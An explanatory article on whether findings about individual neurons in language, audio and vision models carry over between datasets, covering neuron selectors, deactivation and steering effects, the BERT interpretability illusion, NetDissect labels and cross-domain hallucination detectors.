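# Whether findings about individual neurons carry over from one dataset to another

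## What it means for a neuron finding to carry over to another dataset

Researchers in neuron-level interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its neurons, the single numbers that are its smallest working parts. They run a model on examples that people have labelled, such as angry and sad speech or true and false answers. They then look for neurons whose activity correlates with one of the labels, and report them as neurons for anger or for falsehood. The examples often come from a single dataset. Anyone who uses the finding to monitor a model or change its behaviour will be applying it to other data, so it matters whether the finding still holds there.

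*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) studied models that take in speech and answer in text. The models had to name the emotion in clips from several collections, including IEMOCAP, in which actors perform emotional dialogues, and MSP-Podcast, which consists of speech cut from podcasts. Suppose a researcher picks out the neurons associated with anger in the acted clips, then switches them off while the same model classifies the podcast clips. If those neurons help the model recognise anger in general, it should get worse at recognising anger in podcasts and stay about as good at recognising happiness and sadness. If they respond only to something about how actors raise their voices in a studio, the podcast scores should hardly change. The paper reports this kind of test in all six directions between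 three collections, and the effect carried over in part. How much carries over depends on what one counts as a neuron, how one chooses the neurons, and what one measures afterwards.

### Neurons and how researchers log them

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the word "neuron" for any single dimension of the output of any part of a network. Most of the studies that matter here mean something narrower. The models are transformers: stacks of layers that split the input into token positions (pieces of words, or short stretches of sound) and keep a vector $h$ for each position, which every layer updates. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, and in most current models this block has a gate. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, write it, leaving out constant terms,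 as

$$u = hW_u, \qquad v = hW_v, \qquad g = \mathrm{SiLU}(u), \qquad \text{output} = (g \odot v)\,W_o$$

The block multiplies $h$ by two weight matrices to get two long vectors, $u$ and $v$. It applies the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$ to $u$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Then it multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and projects the result back to the size of $h$. Neuron $n$ is the $n$-th coordinate of these intermediate vectors, and its gate value $g_n$ sets how much of $v_n$ gets through to the output. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in total.

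The emotion studies log the gate value $g_n$. Other work, including *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses the product $g_n v_n$ as the neuron's activation. The choice doesn't affect interventions, because zeroing or scaling the gate does the same to the product. It does affect the logged values, because $v_n$ can be negative, which makes the product negative even when the gate value is large and positive.

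SiLU has the same sign as its input, and on the negative side it never falls below about −0.28. A positive gate value therefore means an open gate and a negative one means a gate that is nearly shut, which is why researchers often just count how often the value is positive. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, did this to find neurons that are active for French or Chinese text. The emotion studies do the same per emotion label $e$:

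$$P_n^{(e)} = \frac{\text{token positions in clips labelled } e \text{ where } g_n > 0}{\text{all token positions in clips labelled } e}$$

If the angry clips contain 20,000 usable positions and the neuron's gate value is positive at 8,000 of them, its activation probability $P$ for anger is 0.40. The count excludes padding and special markers. It also excludes every clip that the model misclassified, to keep failures from muddying the statistics. $P$ therefore describes only speech whose emotion the model classifies correctly, which may be a rather different slice of the data on a harder dataset. $P$ also ignores the size of the gate value, so 0.01 counts as much as 5.

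### Choosing the neurons

A selector is a scoring rule that ranks neurons for a concept. Four of the common ones use nothing but $P$.

The simplest selector scores a neuron by its activation frequency, $P_n^{(e)}$. A second measures how concentrated the neuron's activity is. It rescales the neuron's values of $P$ to sum to one over the labels, giving $\tilde P_n^{(e)}$, and computes the entropy $-\sum_e \tilde P_n^{(e)} \ln \tilde P_n^{(e)}$, which is zero for a neuron active under a single label and highest for one equally active under all of them. Researchers look for neurons with low entropy. The mean-deviation selector, MAD, takes the distance from the neuron's average over labels, $|P_n^{(e)} - \bar P_n|$, so it also picks up neurons that are unusually inactive for the label. ConAct, short for contrastive activation margin, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in their work on images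 and culture, finds the label with the highest $P$ and scores the neuron for that label only, by the difference between the highest and second-highest values of $P$.

These rules can disagree completely. Here are four invented neurons and their scores for anger:

| Neuron | P anger | P happiness | P neutral | P sadness | Frequency | Entropy | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
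| B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Frequency ranks A first, although A is active all the time and has nothing to do with anger. Entropy ranks D first, although D is almost never active. Tang and colleagues guard against this with an activity filter that drops neurons whose $P$ stays below a high threshold for every label. With a threshold of 0.3, this filter would remove D, and B would rank first. MAD also ranks B first, although B looks more like a neuron for raised, energetic voices than for anger, and only ConAct ranks C first.

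The fifth selector works differently. Gao and colleagues wanted neurons that help predict a hallucination, meaning an answer that sounds plausible and is false. For each neuron they measured the length of what it adds to its block's output, divided by the length of the whole output, and averaged this over the words of the answer. They put the values for all neurons into one vector $x$ and fitted a linear classifier, $\Pr(\text{false answer}) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$, by minimising

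$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x_i))\,\big] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the answer part of a false response and 0 otherwise. The last term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights times a constant. It pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons left with positive weights are the hallucination neurons, usually fewer than one in a thousand.

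Unlike the other four, this selector scores neurons jointly, so its choice between similar neurons can be arbitrary. If two neurons always have identical values, the classifier can put a weight of 2 on one of them or a weight of 1 on each, with the same predictions and the same penalty of $2\lambda$, so the formula doesn't favor either option. If the neurons are merely similar, the choice depends on accidents of the sample. Similar neurons are common. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B with three question sets, and 19 of the 22 neurons it examined had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out.

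The researcher then uses the ranking or the weights to make a mask, the list of neurons to intervene on. These lists vary widely in length. The emotion studies take the top 0.5% of neurons, which would be about 1,740 in a network the size of Gemma 3 4B, while Cavus and colleagues ended up with between four and ten neurons.

### Switching neurons off and turning them up

Deactivation and steering both change neuron activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. Deactivation sets the chosen neurons' activations to zero. Steering multiplies them by a factor above one, which the emotion studies write as $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ increases them by 50%.

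The researcher then tries every mask on every emotion and records the change in accuracy from the untouched model. The self-effect is the change on the emotion the mask was made for, such as the anger mask on angry clips. The cross-effect is the average change for mismatched pairs, such as the anger mask on sad clips. The self-cross gap is the self-effect minus the cross-effect. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) call this gap the emotion selectivity score. They compute the cross-effect for anger by trying the other emotions' masks on angry clips, but one could equally try the anger mask on the other clips. The two methods can give different results for a single emotion, but their averages over all emotions are equal.

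A specific effect shows up as a clearly negative gap under deactivation and a positive one under steering. Subtracting the change on the other emotions from the change on the matching emotion separates a specific effect from general damage, as the results that Zhao, Schuller and Sisman report for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B show. Their masks were made and tested on the same collection. Zeroing the neurons that the frequency selector chose lowered performance by 7.62 percentage points on the matching emotion and 7.33 points on the others, a gap of −0.29, so the mask had damaged the model generally. Zeroing the ConAct neurons lowered performance by 13.50 points on the matching emotion but raised it by 1.75 points on the others, a gap of −15.25. A random mask of the same size had almost no effect.

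A gap of −15 can come from a loss of 15 points on anger with no change elsewhere, or from a loss of 2 on anger and a gain of 13 elsewhere, so both changes should be reported with it. A model that already recognises an emotion poorly also has little accuracy to lose. In their multilingual study, Zhao and colleagues give this as a likely reason for the weak effects on fear, where accuracy was close to zero for several pairs of model and language. A small self-effect on a new dataset may therefore be due more to the model's low starting accuracy than to the neurons.

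### Four things "it transfers" can mean

Someone who says that a set of anger neurons transfers from acted speech to podcasts could be making any of four claims. (Whether a finding carries over from one model to another is a separate question, for which Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possible kinds of correspondence, from shared function to shared position.)

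One claim is that the neurons respond to the same thing in both places. The check is to compare a neuron's activation probabilities in the two datasets, or to read the inputs that drive it highest in each. This can go wrong in a striking way: Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe a neuron that seems to stand for song titles in one collection of text and for dated historical events in another. (Their neurons are coordinates of the language model BERT's final summary vector for a sentence, not of an MLP block.)

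Another is that the same neurons come out on top when one runs the selector afresh on the target dataset. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number found in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A set of ten and a set of eight with four in common have 14 distinct members, so their overlap is 4/14, or 0.29. Whether an overlap is high depends on the comparison. In the multilingual study, the lists of emotion neurons for different languages mostly overlapped by less than 0.10. Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 0.10 share about 18% of their members, whereas two random draws of 0.5% of a network would overlap by only about 0.0025. When Cavus and colleagues reran their selector on random resamples of a single question set, the average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69, so 1 is not a realistic expectation for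 two different datasets.

A third claim is that a detector built on the neurons still predicts the label. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For hallucination detectors, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, report an average AUROC of 0.783 within a subject domain and 0.563 across domains. But prediction is rather weak evidence about the particular neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from 30 neurons of BERT. Accuracy was 0.91 to 0.95 with neurons chosen by four established selection methods and 0.81 with neurons drawn at random, rising to 0.92 with 100 random neurons. This kind of information is spread widely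 enough that a classifier can find it almost anywhere.

The last claim, the one in the podcast example, is that intervening on the neurons has the same specific effect on the target dataset, with a self-cross gap similar to the one on the source.

A detector can still predict on a new dataset even when the two datasets yield different neurons. Cavus and colleagues selected hallucination neurons separately on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The two lists had no neuron in common. Yet a detector trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, higher than the 0.702 it reached on NQ-Open itself. Correlated neurons explain this, because if many neurons carry much the same signal, two runs can pick different ones and both work. However, AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the answers, and the detector's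 cut-off did not carry over. When it sorted the BioASQ answers into true and false, its balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on the two classes) was 0.540, barely above chance.

An effect can also carry over without showing that the neurons represent the concept being tested. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose twelve neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B by how much zeroing them hurt its answers to ten two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing all twelve cut the model's margin for the right option over the wrong one by 27%. On ten new questions it cut the margin by 24%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz overwrote the twelve with the values they take on other capital questions, the answers did not change, because those values are nearly the same for every question. The neurons supply a roughly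 constant signal that the model needs to answer, so removing it hurts answers to new questions too. A claim about interventions therefore has to include the word "specific", because a drop confined to the right concept is much less likely to happen by accident than one that merely reappears on new data.

### Three ways in which datasets differ

Dataset shift means any difference between the source and target datasets. Machine-learning theory usually treats a dataset as a probability distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The inputs, $p(x)$, can change, as when one collection records actors and the other records podcast guests, who talk differently and use different microphones. The label frequencies, $p(y)$, can change, as when anger is common in one collection and rare in the other. The meaning of the labels, $p(y \mid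 x)$, can also change, so that the two collections' annotators would label the same clip differently.

Differences between datasets affect some measurements more than others. Differences in label frequency are the least troublesome for the emotion studies, because $P$ is a share within one label. Doubling the number of angry clips makes the estimate steadier but does not systematically shift it. AUROC also does not depend on how common the positive cases are. The L1 classifier is more sensitive to label frequency because it learns from the mixture of labels in its training data, and Gao and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of true and false responses.

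A change in the labels can change which neurons are selected, even if the neurons behave exactly as before. IEMOCAP has a label for frustration, but MSP-Podcast, as Zhao, Schuller and Sisman used it, does not. Neuron C from the table has a $P$ of 0.40 for anger and 0.20 for each of the three other emotions. If frustration were added and C had a $P$ of 0.38 for it, which is plausible because anger and frustration sound so alike, C's ConAct margin would fall from 0.20 to 0.02 and it would probably no longer be selected. C would still respond to angry speech as before, so the finding would carry over in the sense of responding to the same thing, but not in the sense of selecting the same neurons.

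Real datasets tend to differ in all of these respects at once. Zhao and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer between their three collections to a combination of speaking style, acoustic conditions and annotation practice. In the multilingual study, each language has only one collection of recordings, so when neurons chosen on Polish fail on Urdu, the cause may be the language, the speakers, or whether the speech was acted.

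## What the same neuron responds to in different collections of text

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of text through the model, sort the sentences by the neuron's activation and read the top of the list. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with BERT's neuron 221. The neuron seemed to stand for song titles in questions from the website Quora and for dated events in Wikipedia passages. In online novels, its top sentences were about people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had read only one of these lists would have come away with a clear description of the neuron that did not fit the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

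### The experiment

The study used four corpora, with 624,712 sentences in total: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from novels. The neurons are the 768 numbers in BERT's summary vector for a sentence, taken from the final layer at a marker in front of the sentence.

The researchers then made 87 lists of ten sentences. For 25 of the lists, they picked a neuron at random and took the ten sentences from one corpus that activated it most. For another 33, they did the same with a random direction, which is a weighted sum of all 768 numbers with random weights. The other 29 lists each contained ten random sentences. Two annotators read each list, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. They noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as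 a topic, a phrase or sentence length.

| Lists | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 from neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| 33 from random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| 29 of random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

So the patterns in the neuron lists did not arise by chance from drawing ten sentences, but they changed with the corpus. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after the researchers merged those that meant the same thing. If a neuron had one pattern per corpus, its count could range from 1, if its meaning stayed the same, to 4, if its meaning changed every time.

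The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A standard 95% interval for 20 lists out of 25 runs from about 61% to 91%, and for 4 out of 29 from about 6% to 31%. The contrast with random sentences is therefore reliable, but the study could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. The samples for single corpora are even smaller, with five to eight neuron lists each. All 14 lists from the two Wikipedia corpora had a pattern, compared with three of the six from the novels.

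### Why the descriptions change

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion to three sources. Probably the most important is that each corpus covers only a small part of what people write. A linear classifier could identify which of the four corpora a sentence came from, based on the sentence's vector, with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space.

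A neuron can compute the same function on two datasets and still appear to respond to different things. Suppose a neuron's activation is $m + t$, where $m$ measures how much a sentence is about music and $t$ measures how closely it is tied to a date. If Quora questions hardly vary in $t$, sorting them by activation is nearly the same as sorting them by $m$, so the neuron looks like a music neuron. It would look like a date neuron on the Wikipedia passages if they vary mostly in $t$.

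Activation values can also differ between corpora. When the ten highest-activating sentences for the same neuron were compared across two corpora, their activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence from one corpus scored higher than every sentence from the other, so a researcher with only the lower-scoring corpus would not have seen the kind of text that activates the neuron most strongly.

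This explains why the patterns differ, but not why even random directions show patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that they appear because BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest out in a direction are often neighbours, and neighbours share topics that may have nothing to do with the direction. The researchers tested this by measuring how closely the similarities among the top ten matched the similarities between each of those sentences and its nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.026 for directions in which the annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). The difference is consistent with this explanation, but both values are tiny, and in the two Wikipedia corpora taken separately it could be chance (p = 0.09 and 0.06). I would read this as one contributing cause.

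A few odd sentences also appear repeatedly. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted without these outlying questions.

The last source is the annotators. The six of them recorded between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, so some of the patterns probably depended on who was reading.

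The selectors for emotion neurons avoid this last problem because nobody has to read a list, but they still have the first one. If the angry clips in a collection are all loud, counting cannot separate anger from loudness.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might represent a concept such as mathematics. If mathematics is a *global* concept, sentences about it become more common along some direction in activation space, wherever one starts. If it is a *dataset-level* concept, this is true only within the region that one corpus occupies. If it is a *local* concept, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but they do not become steadily more common along any direction.

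A description of a neuron holds on any corpus only if it describes a global concept, and lists of the neuron's top ten sentences are a poor way to find one. If a neuron mixes ten global concepts, its list could contain one sentence for each, and an annotator would see nothing in common among them. A list can also show a striking pattern that comes from a local cluster rather than a global concept.

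To look for global concepts without reading through lists, the researchers sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal parts and counted how often a given token occurred in each part. They called the pair of neuron and token monotonic if the count always rose or always fell from each part to the next. They did this for 915 tokens that were reasonably common in all four corpora, which makes about 700,000 pairs.

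In a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of the pairs were monotonic. Between 7% and 11% were monotonic in two given corpora, 3% to 4% in three, and 1.9% in all four. If all 120 possible orders of the five counts were equally likely, the chance of a steady rise or a steady fall in one corpus would be 2/120, or 1.7%. The chance of a steady rise in all four corpora or a steady fall in all four would be $2 \times (1/120)^4$, or about one in a hundred million, and this is the rate to compare with the observed 1.9%.

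A fairer comparison is with the overlap expected if the corpora were unrelated, given the rates observed in each. Multiplying those rates gives about 0.06% for pairs that go the same way in all four corpora. The observed figure is about 1.6%, some 25 times as many (the remaining 0.3% change direction somewhere). So BERT does have directions that keep their relation to a word across very different texts, but the pairs that do so, around 11,000, are a small fraction of those one would report from a single corpus.

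The words that were monotonic for the most neurons include "can", "is", "are", "was" and "that". These are unlike the concepts people hope to find neurons for, such as anger or falsehood, though "god" was also in the top twenty.

### How much of this is about neurons

The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied are not MLP neurons, although *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) lists the study under work on feed-forward layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked informally at two earlier layers and believe the illusion occurs there too, but they did not do a full analysis.

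The result for random directions more seriously limits what the 80% figure shows about neurons. If BERT stored its concepts in individual neurons, their lists should have shown more patterns than the lists for random directions, and they did not. The figure therefore mostly reflects how the corpora are distributed in BERT's activation space and how people read lists. Neurons may still have stable meanings, but a convincing description from one corpus is no evidence that they do.

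There is reason to expect something similar in newer models, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific parts, gives three examples from layer 16 of a small Gemma model. One neuron responds to passages on chemistry, biology and software. Another responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and it had the highest automated description score of the three, 0.93. A researcher who looked for this neuron's top-activating text in mathematics papers would presumably describe it differently from one who looked in novels.

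### The same image units, labelled with two datasets

Vision research offers a more direct test that doesn't depend on human readers, who may see patterns too easily. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used an automatic method, NetDissect, to label the units of a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Each unit is a channel in the network's penultimate layer and applies one detector across the whole image. NetDissect needs a probe dataset of pictures in which people have outlined the objects. It compares the areas where a unit is strongly active with these outlines and gives the unit the label with the highest Jaccard overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area), provided that this exceeds 0.04.

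The researchers labelled the units twice, using the probe datasets ADE20k and Pascal, and 123 units received a label both times. Many of the labels matched or nearly matched, such as "plant" and "potted plant". But the labels were very different for 60 units (49%) according to the paper's main text, or 69 (56%) according to its supplement. For example, unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal, and unit 257 was labelled a tent detector with ADE20k and a bus detector with Pascal.

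The two datasets differ in what they show and how often. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close-ups of a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Part of the disagreement may also arise because NetDissect can only assign labels that the probe dataset contains.

Ramaswamy and colleagues think these units don't simply respond to both concepts, because only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both labels. This check is weaker when a concept is rare in one of the datasets, because the overlap score can't exceed the concept's area divided by the unit's active area. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the total image area and horses cover 0.01% of it, the highest possible score is 0.02, even if the unit responds to every horse. So a unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could easily fail the test.

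They found the same instability in directions. For 32 concepts, they trained a linear classifier on the network's activations, once per dataset, and compared the weights. The classifiers recognised their concepts well, with a mean AUROC above 0.85, but the two weight vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). It's hard to say how much of this is due to the datasets without knowing how similar the vectors from two halves of one dataset would be. As with the L1 classifier for hallucination neurons, quite different weights can recognise the same concept when the inputs are correlated.

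They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the network's last layer on the probe pictures, with the original network's answers as the target, and checking how often the retrained and original networks agree. Agreement was 75.7% for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal, so the ADE20k labels are probably the better guide to what the units do on ordinary scenes. Someone who means to use the network on pictures like Pascal's may still care more about the horses.

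### Broader text and output weights

For a language model, data that resemble the training data must come from a very mixed corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give their use of such a corpus as one of two reasons why their work may escape the illusion. They took 10,000 prompts from the Pile, which combines many smaller corpora, including code, books and academic papers. They then counted the origins of the prompts in 50 top-activating sets. No set came entirely from one part of the Pile, and 36 came from four or more parts. This variety helps, but they concede that a neuron might reach its highest activations in only one kind of text, in which case all its top prompts would be of that kind.

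Their other reason is that they chose a special kind of MLP neuron. The score of neuron $i$ is

$$s_i = \max_t \,\langle w^i_{\text{out}}, e^t \rangle$$

where $w^i_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output weights and $e^t$ the model's vector for token $t$. A neuron with a high score pushes the model towards saying one particular word, so they call it a next-token neuron. The weights are part of the model and stay the same whatever text one feeds in.

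I find this reply convincing about the neuron's effect on the output, but less convincing about what activates it. One of their own examples is a neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes the word "number". One attention head (a component that carries information between positions) activates it in phrases about chart positions, such as "peaked at number one", and another activates it for phone and passport numbers. The neuron would look like one for music charts in a corpus of music journalism, and like one for identity documents in a corpus of application forms.

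*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) takes the idea further and writes whole descriptions from a neuron's weights, by relating them to the model's vocabulary. The paper's comparisons suggest that these descriptions are often more specific than those based on top-activating text, especially for neurons that track syntax or formatting. *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses top-activating text, but pools it from a corpus of chatbot conversations and a corpus of web pages before describing a neuron, and allows several concepts per neuron. Pooling should make the description broader, but it mixes the examples before anyone can check whether the neuron responds to different things in each corpus.

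### Testing a description on new text

Researchers can also test a description of a neuron by using it to predict when the neuron fires in text that wasn't used to write the description. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) took the 20 passages that most activated each MLP neuron of a six-layer model, used ten to work out which words in which contexts made it fire, and predicted its firing in the other ten. The average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted firings that occurred) with recall (the share of actual firings that were predicted), was 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last. This was a mild test, since all the passages came from one corpus and each neuron was tested on passages from the same top-20 list used to describe it.

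In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested neurons on text further from the original. They sampled 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons from those that scored at least 0.8. The score is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and the ones GPT-4 predicts from the description. For each description, another model listed words that fit it and put them in new sentences, and the researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. Precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

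These were supposed to be the best descriptions, and among them a higher original score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain why with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that says "2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score rests on ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five drawn at random. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the mistake almost never costs anything. A new corpus full of dates would expose it immediately. (They also intervened on the neurons, a stronger test, and found no evidence that the model used them for the concepts described.)

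More recent work confirms that this kind of score can mislead. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, found that many high-scoring neurons in a Llama model had low purity, meaning that text unrelated to the description also activated them strongly. The top tenth by score had slightly worse purity than the full sample. The researchers' own descriptions, written from the training part of the Pile, had better purity. These were tested on a separate part of the Pile, so the result is evidence about new text from the same corpus, not text from a different one.

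*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explains that checking whether a neuron's top-activating inputs match its description measures only recall. For neuron 221, this check shows that the top ten inputs are all questions about songs, but not how many other questions about songs fail to activate it. In the paper's tests, doubling the number of inputs labeled with a concept, by adding the label to random inputs, never lowered recall. Only five of the 18 measures tested, including F1, reliably detected both added and missing labels.

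A better measure can't make up for a narrow corpus, though. In one example, a neuron fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on bears, monkeys or flamingos. "Pet" correctly gets a higher F1 score than "animal" as a description of the neuron. Without the bears, monkeys and flamingos, the two descriptions fit exactly the same pictures, so every measure gives them the same score.

The same limit applies to the formal guarantees in Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose one picks the best-fitting of $|C|$ candidate labels on a probe dataset of $n$ examples, and measures fit by accuracy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen label's true accuracy is then within

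$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the best available. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 pictures and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 0.05. They also resample the probe dataset 100 times and report every label needed to cover at least 95 of the results, which shows how much a label depends on the luck of the draw.

Both methods assume that the examples come from the distribution one cares about. The best label for unit 239 may change if Pascal is used instead of ADE20k, but a larger sample from ADE20k would only make "pool table" look more certain.

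## Detectors built from neurons, tested on other question sets

A neuron whose description fails on new text may still be a useful predictor there. Hallucination is the best-studied case. A detector that reads a model's neurons as the model answers could warn users of false answers, but only if it works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues trained such detectors on trivia questions and found that they also worked on biomedical ones. Later results range from good transfer to none, and much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of hallucination.

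### How the detectors are built

Gao and colleagues began with TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. They asked the model each question ten times with random sampling, and kept the question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. Refusals did not count as wrong answers. This left 1,000 questions that the model consistently got right and 1,000 that it consistently got wrong.

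GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that state the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". The researchers averaged each neuron's share of its block's output over the answer words, and separately over all the other words. This gives the classifier two examples per response, and only the answer words of false responses count as positive. The answer words of true responses are included as negatives so that the classifier doesn't pick neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, and the other words are included so that it doesn't pick neurons that are active throughout a response.

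The hallucination neurons are those that keep a positive weight under the L1 penalty. The researchers tried several penalty strengths and chose the one with the highest sum of the detector's accuracy on held-out responses and the model's TriviaQA score with the chosen neurons suppressed. Including the TriviaQA score screens out neurons that the model needs in order to answer at all.

For the test they sampled one answer per question and balanced true and false answers. NQ-Open and BioASQ served as target datasets, along with a set of questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". These are the average accuracies over six models, next to those of classifiers built on equally many random neurons:

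| Question set | Hallucination neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (source) | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| NQ-Open | 68.8% | 57.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| Things that don't exist | 80.9% | 62.3% |

The detectors score seven to ten points lower on the other two sets of real questions but still do much better than random neurons. The results behind the last row vary widely, from 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B to 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, where random neurons did better (50.6%). All four sets ask for a short fact in free text, so this is transfer between fairly similar tasks.

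### Six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi moved further from trivia. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and ran five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on them. Besides TriviaQA, the datasets were CaseHOLD (pick the holding of a court case from five options), FinancialPhraseBank (judge whether a sentence about a company is positive, negative or neutral), ARC-Challenge (four-option school science), ETHICS (say whether an action is wrong) and Devign (say whether a piece of code has a vulnerability). They trained a detector on each and tested it on all six. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the models:

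| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

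The detectors average 0.783 when tested on the domain they were built from and 0.563 on other domains. The gap appears in every model, from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. Code is a poor test of transfer because the detectors barely work on it even when they were built from it, but excluding code only raises the cross-domain average to 0.59.

The averages also do not show how much scores vary between models. The legal detector scores 0.779 on moral questions in Nemotron-4B and 0.256 in Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 150 cross-domain results for single models, 42 are below 0.5.

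Some of this is noise, because the test sets are small, with between 26 and 264 items. If a detector is useless, its AUROC on $n_1$ false and $n_0$ true answers varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

For a balanced test set of 26 questions, 13 of each class, the standard error is about 0.12, so scores between 0.27 and 0.73 are compatible with guessing. The set of moral questions for Llama-3.1-8B is this small. The trivia detector scored 0.876 on it, higher than the 0.805 of the detector trained on moral questions, but the difference probably reflects the sample more than the neurons.

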